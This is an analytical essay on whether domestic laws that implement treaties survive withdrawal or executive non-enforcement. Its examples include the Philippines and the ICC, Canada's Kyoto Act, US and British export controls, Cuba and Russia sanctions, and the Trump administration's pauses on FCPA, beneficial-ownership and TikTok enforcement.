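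Other treaties may explain some of the continuity. Turkey is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and in *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009) the European Court of Human Rights held the country responsible for failing to protect a woman from her son-in-law, who killed her after years of threats. The judgment predates both the Istanbul Convention and Law 6284. A Turkish government that repealed the law would have risked more judgments like it.

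Domestic politics probably mattered more. Erdoğan's alliance had the votes in parliament to repeal the law in 2021 but did not try. When the New Welfare Party, a small Islamist party, demanded changes to the law in return for supporting his re-election in 2023, prominent women in Erdoğan's own party publicly defended it. This fits the prediction that repeal will meet organised resistance when a law gives a group something valuable. Women who might need a protection order have an interest in keeping Law 6284, while few voters would notice any loss if their country left a monitoring scheme.

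### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in December 2002. It promised to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who thought the target unrealistic, took office in 2006. They lacked a majority in the House of Commons, so the opposition parties were able to pass the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in June 2007 against the government's wishes.

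The Act required the government to publish a climate plan every year and to make whatever regulations were necessary to meet the fixed Kyoto target. Its wording was strong, but it left every practical decision to ministers who opposed it. It also could not commit public money, because it began as a bill from an ordinary member of Parliament.

In its first plan, published that August, the government said Canada would not meet the target. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked the Federal Court to order compliance. In *Friends of the Earth v. Canada* (2008), Justice Robert Barnes refused. He thought a court might be able to act if the minister produced no plan at all, but that judging whether a plan was good enough involved scientific and policy choices for which the government answered to Parliament. An appeal failed in 2009, and in 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to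 hear the case.

The Conservatives won a majority in the May 2011 election, and the government gave notice of withdrawal from the Protocol that December. The environment minister, Peter Kent, complained that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. China was a party but had no binding target. Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of Parliament, sued, arguing that the Act prevented ministers from leaving. The Federal Court rejected his claim in *Turp v. Canada* (2012), holding that the government's power over treaties included withdrawal and that the Act had not taken that power away.

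Parliament had repealed the Act in June 2012 as part of a long budget bill, less than three weeks before the judgment and almost six months before the withdrawal took effect in December. Strictly speaking, then, Canada provides no evidence of how an implementing statute works after a withdrawal.

Canada's experience supports the prediction that vetoes matter. The Act survived while the government lacked a majority in the House of Commons, but Parliament repealed it about thirteen months after a single party gained control of the House. The case also shows that a repeal can pass inside a larger package, here a budget bill. It gives less support to the idea that a statute protects a commitment while it is in force. Emissions stayed far above the target throughout the Act's five years, even though the treaty still bound Canada. Withdrawal relieved the government of having to account for its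 failure to comply, but did not cause that failure.

The Act might have done better if Parliament had included a carbon price or limits for particular industries, because these would have given companies duties that courts know how to enforce. Instead, it instructed the cabinet to achieve a national result, which left judges with very little they could enforce.

### Hungary: a member without the law

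Hungary ratified the Rome Statute in 2001 but never fully incorporated it into Hungarian law. In November 2024 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, over the war in Gaza. He visited Budapest on 3 April 2025 as a guest of Viktor Orbán's government, which did not arrest him and announced that day that it would leave the ICC.

As a member, Hungary had a clear duty to arrest him. Its ministers had argued that they could not, because the treaty was not part of Hungarian law. ICC judges rejected that argument in July 2025 and found that Hungary had failed to meet its obligations. Under international law, a state cannot justify breaking a treaty by pointing to gaps in its own law, and the Rome Statute requires its members to have domestic procedures for cooperation.

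The Philippines, which had an implementing law but was no longer a member of the court, surrendered its suspect, while Hungary, still a member but without a full implementing law, let Netanyahu go. The politics of the two cases suggest a simpler explanation than Hungary's missing statute. Orbán was a close ally of Netanyahu, and Marcos had become an opponent of the Dutertes. A Hungarian implementing act would have removed an excuse and might have allowed a prosecutor or judge to seek an arrest, but a government that had invited Netanyahu was unlikely to send the police to arrest him.

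Hungary's withdrawal never took effect. The government gave notice in June 2025, which would have ended its membership a year later, but parliament formally cancelled the withdrawal in late May 2026, according to Ochoa. The case is therefore evidence about compliance without a full domestic law, but not about what remains after a state leaves.

### The cases side by side

These cases show that a state can surrender a suspect to the ICC six years after leaving it, but not how often statutes preserve compliance. The Philippine law became famous because officials used it against a former president, and a law that officials quietly stopped applying after an exit would have attracted far less attention. The governments also chose which treaties to leave and which laws to keep. Duterte and Erdoğan kept laws that helped them defend their exits, so the survival of those laws is weak evidence of what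 would happen to a law that a president wanted to get rid of. Nobody can observe the Philippines without Republic Act 9851 or Turkey without Law 6284, and statistical comparisons of many countries only partly make up for that. Finally, none of these treaties limited weapons, and only Kyoto imposed large costs on companies with foreign competitors.

| Country | Is the law still on the books? | Did officials enforce it? | Did the state do what the treaty required? |
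|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines (left the ICC in 2019) | Yes | Sometimes: a conviction in 2019 and Duterte's surrender in 2025, but little action at home over the drug campaign | Partly: it surrendered Duterte, but without the hearing before a local judge that Article 59 describes |
| Turkey (left the Istanbul Convention in 2021) | Yes | Yes, but often poorly, both before and after the exit | Partly: protection orders continue, but international monitoring under the Convention has ended |
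| Canada (left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012) | No: Parliament repealed it before the exit took effect | Hardly: ministers published plans that would not meet the target, and courts would not intervene | No: emissions were far above the target even while Canada was a member |
| Hungary (cancelled its exit from the ICC in 2026) | It never fully had one | There was no full law to enforce | No: it did not arrest Netanyahu in 2025, while it was still a member |

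## Export controls: what lasts and what changes

Export controls are more like arms control than a criminal court or a convention on domestic violence is. They keep weapons, and goods used to make them, away from particular countries, and they cost companies sales that foreign competitors may win. The American and British systems have lost part of their legal or international basis several times since 1994, and most of the rules survived each time.

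### How a licence works

Many of the goods that governments control are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. An American company that wants to sell a precision machine tool abroad first looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the entry and the destination, so a tool that can go to Canada without a licence may need one for China. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for an exception. A product that isn't on the list can still need a licence if the buyer is a foreign army or a suspected weapons programme.

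The company applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, explain that the State, Defense and Energy departments can review any application. A department that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection, and disputes can go up through three committees to the president. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater.

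In 2019 only 0.4 per cent of American exports by value needed a licence. Officials reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods, approved about 85 per cent, refused just over 1 per cent and returned the rest because they were incomplete or unnecessary. Fergusson and colleagues suggest that refusals are rare partly because companies know which sales officials would refuse and don't apply. How strict the system is therefore depends mostly on which items and destinations the list covers, and officials can change both without a new statute.

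### Agreements that are not treaties

Four international groups coordinate these national lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear exports. Most entries on the American list follow commitments the United States made in these groups.

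All four are voluntary. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, describes Wassenaar as "not bound by a treaty" and therefore without a formal way to enforce compliance. A government can stop following Wassenaar's lists without breaking a treaty, and a company that ships a listed machine without permission breaks only national law.

Most export control law has no treaty to implement, so strictly speaking it is not implementing legislation. But it is already in the same position as an implementing act after a government withdraws from the treaty, because no binding international obligation requires it and its legal force comes entirely from domestic law.

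### The end of CoCom

From 1949 the United States and its allies aligned their embargoes on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, which eventually had 17 members. Members could block one another's sales, but CoCom had no power over companies, so each country needed its own export law.

CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, before they had settled on a replacement. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, they agreed to keep using CoCom's lists as the basis for national controls in the meantime. Governments worked from those lists for 31 months after CoCom closed, until its successor's lists took effect on 1 November 1996.

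Members could no longer block one another's sales. Each government decided on its own licences, and the members of Wassenaar never restored the veto. The target also changed. Russia, which CoCom had been set up to contain, joined the successor group in September 1995.

CoCom's closure was an easy test for national law because the members wanted the control lists to continue. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997), they had been negotiating a successor for a year when CoCom closed. National law can evidently keep controls in force during a gap in international cooperation, but this case doesn't show whether it can do so when a government wants to end them.

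### Twenty-four years on emergency powers

The United States lost its main export control statute in the same year. Congress had passed its first comprehensive peacetime controls in 1949, set them to expire in 1951, and then kept renewing them for almost twenty years. Later renewals were less reliable. When the Export Administration Act of 1969 lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls going by invoking the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917.

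Congress passed a new Export Administration Act in 1979, and it too lapsed repeatedly. Each time, the president turned to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate nearly all foreign economic transactions. Apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001, this law was the legal basis for the whole dual-use system from 1994 until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. The president had to issue a notice every year to continue the emergency, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*.

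The export rules hardly changed when the statute expired, because the president had a second source of power and wanted to use it. In the worked example of a sunset clause, by contrast, the restriction fell to zero. Four presidents from both parties chose to keep the controls, but no law required them to. A president who disliked export controls could have ended most of them by declining to sign the annual notice, so the lapsed statute provided almost no lock-in.

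The stopgap also shaped the permanent law. Congress had barred presidents from using the emergency law to restrict the flow of information and informational materials, and it copied that limit into the 2018 Act. Fergusson and colleagues attribute this to the system's long reliance on emergency powers.

### The British copy

Britain's case is closer to an actual treaty exit. While Britain was in the EU, its dual-use controls came from a 2009 EU regulation that applied directly in British law. Leaving the EU would have removed them, so Parliament converted existing EU law into domestic law first. The copied regulation still governs exports from Great Britain, according to the government's guidance, *Export controls*. Ministers had to edit the text to make it work, for example by replacing "Community" with "United Kingdom".

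Northern Ireland kept the EU's rules on dual-use exports under a separate agreement. When the EU replaced its 2009 regulation in 2021, the new one applied in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. The law firm Fieldfisher noted that the 2009 version remained in force in Great Britain.

Ministers have since changed the copied regulation. In December 2022 they removed Russia as a permitted destination under the general authorisations inherited from the EU (Strong, 2022, *NTE 2022/32*). In 2025 they moved 17 national entries on sensitive technologies, including quantum computers and advanced chips, into the regulation and added six new ones. The Export Control Joint Unit's official notice to exporters, *NTE 2025/30* (2025), cited Britain's international commitments and the convenience of matching the rules in Northern Ireland. Five years after the exit, ministers chose to bring the British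 list closer to the EU's, although EU law no longer required it in Great Britain.

EU countries immediately became foreign destinations, so companies in Great Britain now need a licence to send them controlled goods, although a general licence is available for these sales.

The substance of the treaty's rules survived Britain's withdrawal, but here too ministers wanted them to survive. Britain also stayed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the other export control groups, so its allies still expected similar controls.

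### What the 2018 Act fixes and what it delegates

The current American statute, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter (2019), has no expiry date. It says the president "shall control" exports, and the Commerce Department must list controlled items and foreign buyers who threaten national security, and require licences, so a president who abolished export controls altogether would be breaking the law.

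Congress let officials decide most of what the controls cover. The Act names hardly any products apart from weapons themselves and whole plants for making chemical weapons ingredients. The Commerce Department decides which products to list, including which AI chips, and can create exceptions "as warranted". The Act exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. The president need only notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the regulations.

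A few rules are firmer. Commerce must refuse a licence to any American whose work would contribute materially to a nuclear explosive, a missile, or a chemical or biological weapon. Exports need a licence if they could strengthen the armed forces of a government that repeatedly supports terrorism, and officials must tell Congress at least 30 days before granting one.

Even the terrorism rule depends on a finding by the Secretary of State. The State Department first made that finding about Cuba in 1982, under an earlier law. President Obama's administration rescinded it in May 2015, but by 2021 Cuba was back on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The rule's wording matters less to an exporter than whether a country is on that list. To remove a country, the president must certify to Congress that its government has changed, or give 45 days' notice and certify that the government has not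 supported terrorism for six months.

Congress also ordered the executive to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and to require a licence for sending them to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. In November 2018 Commerce asked for comments on 14 broad categories, among them artificial intelligence and robotics. By June 2021 it had added only narrow controls, such as one on software that automates the analysis of geospatial images. Several of these controls came from a 2019 agreement among Wassenaar members. Some members of Congress complained about the pace, but the Act set no deadline, named no technologies, and lets Commerce write exceptions to the licence requirement.

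### Does the authority outlast the content?

The content of export controls can outlast the authority behind them, although these episodes seem to suggest the reverse. Between 1994 and 2018 the statute lapsed but the regulations stayed. CoCom's lists outlasted CoCom, and the EU's rules outlasted British membership. The 2018 Act kept every existing regulation and licence in force until officials changed them.

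The content of the controls has mostly changed at quieter times. In 1969 Congress replaced a near-embargo on the Communist bloc, and in 1977 it decided that Communist status alone would no longer determine whether a country faced controls. Over time Commerce removed licence requirements from much of the technology trade with China, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) describes, partly because the technology had become more widely available and partly because businesses wanted the sales. The first Trump administration then tightened the rules on China, notably for the telecommunications company Huawei.

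The Obama administration made one of the largest changes during the 1979 statute's lapse. It moved less sensitive military parts from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, where a new exception let many go to friendly countries without an individual licence. The two departments' combined caseload fell from 104,133 applications in 2010 to 71,294 in 2018.

Officials tend to keep the rules when their legal basis is disrupted and to change them later, as technology, trade and rivalries change. This supports the prediction that delegated authority is a statute's main weakness. There is also some support for the prediction about free rivals. American companies complained in the 1960s that U.S. controls were stricter than CoCom's and were sending business to European and Japanese competitors. Since 1969 Congress has told officials to consider whether a buyer could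 get the same product elsewhere.

The 2018 Act takes the same approach to new technologies. The State Department must propose adding them to the international groups' lists. If a group has not added a technology within three years, officials can decide whether a US-only control is still worth keeping.

### Cuba: an embargo written into law

Congress has sometimes also tried to keep presidents from changing the content of the controls. President Kennedy proclaimed an embargo on trade with Cuba in February 1962, and the Treasury has run it through regulations since 1963. Presidents could have lifted it until the LIBERTAD Act of 1996, often called Helms-Burton, codified the embargo "as in effect on March 1, 1996", as quoted by Lawfare, a legal affairs site. A president can now suspend the embargo only after determining that Cuba has a transition government, and must end it once Cuba has a democratically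 elected one.

When Congress wrote the Cuba embargo into law, it also wrote in the Treasury's power to license exceptions, because the regulations it codified prohibit transactions "except as specifically authorized by the Secretary of the Treasury". The Congressional Research Service's *Cuba Sanctions* concludes that the president still has broad authority to amend the regulations but cannot eliminate them.

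Obama used that authority heavily. In January 2011 he announced wider permission to travel and send money to Cuba, which the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Presidential Authority to Modify Economic Sanctions Against Cuba* calls significant. After announcing a policy of normal relations in December 2014, he acknowledged that he couldn't lift the embargo himself. His administration then eased it five times in less than two years, in areas such as banking, telecommunications and trade. Trump reversed some of this in 2017 but left most of it in place. He has gone much further in his second term. His administration has severely limited oil shipments to the island since January 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*.

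Other provisions gave presidents less room. According to The National Law Review, a 2000 law prevents the Treasury from authorising travel to Cuba outside 12 categories, which rules out ordinary tourism. Obama could therefore widen the permitted categories but could not allow tourist travel. A 1992 law bars licences for most trade between Cuba and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. These limits work like the lowest level in the worked example of a delegated range.

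Some of the embargo's older legal authority also needs renewal every year. *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year* (Colon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Trump extended the relevant part of the Trading with the Enemy Act until 14 September 2027. Presidents have kept renewing the authority, but if one let it expire, the 1996 codification would be a strong argument that the embargo continued anyway.

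### Russia: a law that makes the president wait

In August 2017 Congress, worried that Trump would lift sanctions on Russia, required the president to report to it before ending or waiving certain sanctions, or issuing a licence that "significantly alters" policy towards Russia. Under the U.S. Code, the president must then wait 30 days, or 60 if he reports between 10 July and 7 September. Congress can use that time to pass a resolution of disapproval.

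Because of *INS v. Chadha*, the resolution has to go to the president like any other bill. If he vetoes it, he must wait ten more days, and then he can act unless two-thirds of each house votes to override him. The law therefore guarantees a delay and a chance for Congress to vote, but a simple majority cannot stop him.

The first major test came in December 2018, when the Treasury announced that it would lift sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal and two other companies linked to the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. The following month, senators voted 57 to 42 to advance a resolution of disapproval, with 11 Republicans joining the Democrats, but they needed 60 votes, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The House overwhelmingly approved the measure a day later, according to The Texas Tribune, but it had already failed in the Senate.

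The Senate's sixty-vote threshold protected the statute in the worked example, but here it made the easing of sanctions harder to block. Under the 2017 law, an easing takes effect unless Congress stops it, so the side that wanted to keep the sanctions had to find the votes.

The law covers only sanctions that existed when it passed, so the thousands imposed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 mostly fall outside it, according to a summary from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, *No Oil Profits for Enemies (NOPE) Act* (2026). On 12 March 2026 the Treasury issued a licence allowing the sale and delivery of Russian oil already at sea, as OFAC announced in *Issuance of Russia-related General License* (2026). By 18 May it had replaced the licence with a third revision covering oil loaded up to 17 April, according to World Oil's *U.S. extends waiver for certain Russian oil cargo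 transactions* (2026).

These licences arguably needed review anyway, because the clause on licences that "significantly" alter policy is not limited to the older sanctions. But the administration first judges what is significant, and the law exempts routine licences. Four Democratic and four Republican senators, including Gallego, proposed a bill that would treat every licence affecting Russian energy as significant.

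A newer Russia law shows that a fixed rule can have little effect if the president can waive it. Congress passed a bipartisan act, associated with Senator Lindsey Graham, that imposed sanctions on Russia and heavy tariffs on large buyers of its oil. Raufoglu reported in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect* that Trump waived nearly all of the substantive measures in October 2026, days before they were due to take effect. CBS News' *Trump waives tariffs on largest buyers of Russian oil* linked the decision to his efforts to bring down prices.

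That month he also agreed a deal to import Russian diesel. A bipartisan group of senators argued that the deal broke a 2022 statute banning Russian energy imports (Liebergen, *Senators say Trump's Russian diesel deal violates US law*, 2026). Six Republicans signed a letter against the deal (Roll Call, *Bipartisan chorus to Trump*, 2026). Lawmakers then warned American banks, ports and fuel-industry groups that helping with the imports could lead to congressional investigations and legal action (Raufoglu, *Amid Legal Uncertainty, US Lawmakers Warn Banks, Ports Over Russian Diesel Imports*).

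The warnings point to one way a statute is stronger than an executive order. If a statute does forbid the imports, a bank that relies on this president's permission may have to defend itself under the next president. That risk could discourage some companies even when the current government supports the trade.

### Choosing what to fix

The table compares these designs by what it takes to loosen a rule and what happens if Congress does not act.

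| Design | Example | How a president loosens the rule | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated list | The Commerce Control List | Commerce amends it after the president notifies two committees | The looser rule takes effect |
| Fixed rule with a broad waiver | The Russia sanctions waived in October 2026 | Signs a waiver | The waiver takes effect |
| Congressional review | The 2017 Russia sanctions law | Reports to Congress and waits 30 or 60 days | The easing takes effect after the wait |
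| Expiry date | The Export Administration Act of 1979 | Lets it lapse and does not replace it with emergency powers | The rule ends |
| Fixed rule with a narrow exception or none | The limits on travel to Cuba | Asks Congress to change the law | The rule stays |

Only the last design protects a rule when Congress is inactive or divided, as it usually is. Congress could make a review law nearly as strong by requiring its approval before the president eases a rule, instead of giving itself a chance to disapprove. The president would then need enough votes to ease the rule, and a sixty-vote threshold in the Senate would make that harder.

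Writing the whole control list into statute would be a mistake, because technical lists go out of date. The chemical schedules in the 1998 chemical weapons act already carry that risk, and a list of computer chips would age much faster. Congress could instead write a short list of items or destinations that only it can remove, and let an agency add others and later remove those additions.

A fixed rule also makes bargaining harder. Sanctions are supposed to change another government's behaviour, so a president needs to be able to offer relief. President Clinton made a version of this objection when he signed the Cuba law in 1996. The objection is weaker for a rule that keeps weapons technology out of dangerous hands, because the government usually isn't offering to lift that rule in a bargain.

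## Laws that stayed in force but were not enforced

Even a rule that no president can waive needs officials to apply it. Non-enforcement is an executive decision not to apply a statute that remains in force. It requires no vote in Congress and sometimes no written order. Since early 2025 the American government has suspended or sharply narrowed its enforcement of laws on foreign bribery, anonymous companies and the video app TikTok. The United States had not left any of the agreements or bodies connected with these laws, and the TikTok law had no treaty behind it at all. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how leaving an agreement or body affects a statute, though they are good evidence of what an unwilling executive can do to one.

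### Why courts rarely step in

The Constitution tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". But no government can pursue every offence, and judges have long left the choice of cases to prosecutors. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court gave agencies similar freedom. Prisoners facing lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that an agency must weigh its chances of success against its limited staff, and that it does not coerce anyone when it declines to act.

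Congress can overcome the presumption by writing clear standards for when an agency must act. The Supreme Court also left open whether judges could intervene against a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abdicating a statutory duty. It has not yet struck down a policy on that ground.

A challenger must also have standing to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states argued that the Biden administration's immigration priorities violated statutes under which officials "shall" arrest certain non-citizens. Eight justices agreed that the states lacked standing. The majority opinion relied on an older principle that a person ordinarily has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. The word "shall" in an implementing act may therefore have little effect unless someone has a right to enforce it.

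The president's control of staff and money matters at least as much. A 1974 law limits presidents' power to withhold money Congress has appropriated, but Congress often funds an agency's work in a lump sum. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review how an agency divides such a sum. A president who wants fewer bribery cases can reassign the prosecutors without withholding any money.

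### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. It is twenty years older than the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, and Congress amended it in 1998 to meet US duties under the convention. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil cases against listed companies.

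In February 2025, President Trump said of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), "It sounds good on paper but practically it's a disaster," according to IBA Global Insight's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. In his order of 10 February, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), he told the attorney general to start no new FCPA investigations or cases for 180 days, unless she made an individual exception, and to review all existing ones. The order's stated reason was that enforcement harmed American companies' ability to compete.

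Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, pointed out in a letter to the OECD that Article 5 of the convention forbids considerations of "national economic interest" from influencing the investigation or prosecution of foreign bribery. The executive order did not change the text of the FCPA, but its purpose arguably breached the treaty that the Act helps carry out.

The pause ended early, on 9 June, when the deputy attorney general issued the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). Prosecutors were to favour cases involving drug cartels, harm to identifiable American companies, or threats to national security, and they needed a senior official's approval for every new case. According to a footnote, the most significant FCPA cases had been overwhelmingly against foreign companies. This undercuts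 the order's complaint, since a law used mostly against foreign bribers would tend to help their American competitors.

The number of cases fell sharply. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counted seven Justice Department actions in 2025, the fewest since the law firm began keeping track in 2010, and none by the SEC. WilmerHale found that in Trump's first term, under the same statute, the two agencies had averaged more than 40 and 14 actions a year, respectively.

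Some of the decline came earlier. The department's website listed 65 actions in 2019 and 24 in 2024, according to JURIST's *Trump administration pauses prosecutions of individuals and entities bribing foreign officials* (2025). Other counts for 2019 are lower, so figures from different lists are not directly comparable. Enforcement also tends to be slow in a new president's first year.

The closed investigations are better evidence of weaker enforcement than the annual count. The review ended about half of the active FCPA investigations, according to Just Security's *A Year Later* (2026), written by a former State Department anti-corruption coordinator. The SEC's specialist unit lost its leaders and its status, and the Justice Department cut its prosecutors. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) records that the department also released several companies, including ABB and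 Honeywell, early from settlements that had required them to improve their conduct.

In 2026 the department continued to bring some cases but dropped others. In May it asked a judge in Brooklyn to dismiss charges against Gautam Adani, an Indian billionaire accused of joining a scheme to pay about $265 million in bribes. Federal rules require a judge's permission to drop an indictment. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026), Judge Nicholas Garaufis found the government's reasons inadequate and ordered it to supply better ones. He also made Adani state under oath whether he knew of any promise made in return for the dismissal, and in July Adani said he did not. A judge can embarrass the government by questioning its reasons, but has no prosecutors to take over the case.

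Yet the Justice Department still enforces the FCPA in some cases. In July it reached a settlement with the Scoular Company, a Nebraska agricultural business. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) lists two guilty pleas in FCPA cases that month, and a judge's refusal to overturn a banker's conviction over a Ghanaian power plant. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that on 16 November the department announced the first case under a newer law against foreign officials who demand bribes.

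Other members could question the United States because it was still a party to the convention. A government that had withdrawn would not have owed anyone a report. In March 2025, members voiced concern at the OECD's working group on bribery and invited the United States to report back in June, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). Just Security reports that the Justice Department did not attend the March meeting.

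### Anonymous companies

The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies in the United States to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them. It brought American law closer to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The standards are not a treaty, but FATF inspects its members and publishes ratings.

Congress passed the Act by an unusually strong vote, as part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021 when both houses overrode President Trump's veto. He had vetoed the bill mainly over other matters. Reporting began in January 2024 and applied to tens of millions of businesses, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

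Within two months of returning to office, Trump's administration had ended the reporting duty for nearly all the companies subject to it. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American citizens or domestic companies for failing to report. Later that month its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, issued an interim rule exempting domestic companies. The rule relied on a clause in the Act that lets the Treasury secretary exempt further classes of company by regulation, if two other officials agree and he finds that those companies' reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to law enforcement. The administration used the clause to exempt most of the companies the Act covered, though Congress had presumably meant it for marginal cases.

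FinCEN announced the final rule making this change on 11 August 2026, and it took effect three days later. Only certain foreign companies registered in the United States must still report, and only about their foreign owners. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks lost a database they had hoped to use when checking customers.

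The rule went beyond non-enforcement because it removed the legal duty itself. It is an extreme example of the weakness of delegated authority, which also affects export controls. Two-thirds of both houses had voted for the Act over a president's veto, and the same president later removed most of its effect without seeking their approval.

FATF's assessors visited in March 2026, a year after the interim rule (FATF, 2026). They rated American transparency about company ownership "Low", the worst grade, and put the country into enhanced follow-up, which requires it to report back more often. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) describes both decisions. Trade publications covered the finding at the start of December, including PYMNTS in *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026). The finding came nearly four months after the final rule, and no American court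 has to give it any effect.

### TikTok

The TikTok law gave the president far less discretion. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, signed in April 2024, named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. From 19 January 2025, it barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting the app unless ByteDance had sold it. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025.

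On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general to wait 75 days before enforcing the law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American business. He did not make the certification the law required for an extension. He issued further orders in April and June and two in September, the last of which approved a plan for a sale. A joint venture with a majority of non-Chinese investors took over the American business on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent, the most the law allows. Critics doubt that the sale satisfies the law's ban on cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm that recommends videos.

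Congress let only the attorney general enforce the Act, and Trump warned in his first order that any attempt by states or private parties to enforce it would encroach on executive power. TikTok's competitors might have shown an injury, but they had no right to sue under the Act.

The law still affected companies for a while. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each user who could get the app, or about $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American stores for more than three weeks after Trump's order. They restored it in February 2025, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable. The president's promise not to enforce the law was evidently not enough for their lawyers. The statute also arguably helped bring about the sale, though on the president's timetable and perhaps on looser terms than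 Congress wanted.

### Birds and oil pits

An executive can also announce that a statute never covered certain conduct. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Missouri v. Holland*, makes it a crime to kill protected birds "by any means or in any manner" without permission. From the 1970s, prosecutors applied it to companies whose operations killed birds unintentionally, for example in uncovered oil pits. BP agreed to pay $100 million under the Act after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

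The Interior Department has since changed its position repeatedly on whether the Act covers these deaths. In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, its chief lawyer concluded that it does. In December 2017, under Trump, a deputy exercising the chief lawyer's authority concluded that the Act covers only actions directed at birds, such as hunting. A federal judge in New York set that opinion aside in August 2020, but the department wrote its narrow reading into a regulation in January 2021. The Biden administration revoked the regulation that autumn. In April 2025 the department restored the December 2017 opinion.

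Congress did not amend the ban during this period, and the treaty behind it remained in force. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the ban covers accidental deaths, so each side had some legal support. A vague prohibition gives a new administration more room for reinterpretation than a precise one. If Congress had written "including by accident" into the Act, the department's lawyers would have had very little to reinterpret.

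A published interpretation of a law is easier to challenge in court than an unannounced decision to bring no cases or to send inspectors elsewhere. Environmental groups and several states won the 2020 ruling because they challenged the department's reading of the law, which judges can review, rather than its choice of whom to prosecute.

But a published interpretation may also protect companies for longer. A firm that relied on an official opinion that its conduct was legal can later argue that punishing it would be unfair. The bribery order does not give firms this protection, because it expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

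### Bills that come due later

Foreign bribery remained illegal during the enforcement pause. Prosecutors have five years to charge a bribe and six to charge the related accounting crimes, according to Baker Botts' *Takeaways from the Pause on Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement*. Proskauer, another law firm, warned clients of "enforcement whiplash" and noted that the five-year period can stop running for up to three years while the government seeks evidence abroad.

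Suppose a company paid a bribe on 10 February 2025, the day of the order. Prosecutors could charge it until February 2030, about a year after the president's term ends. A year is short for a bribery investigation, which often takes several, but the pause for foreign evidence could extend the deadline to 2033. A bribe paid in the last week of the term could be charged until at least January 2034.

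Once prosecutors have filed charges, a case can last much longer. The aircraft maintenance company BizJet settled in March 2012, and in April 2013 the department announced charges against Jald Jensen, a former BizJet sales manager, and three of his colleagues. Panamanian police caught Jensen in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty on 30 October 2026.

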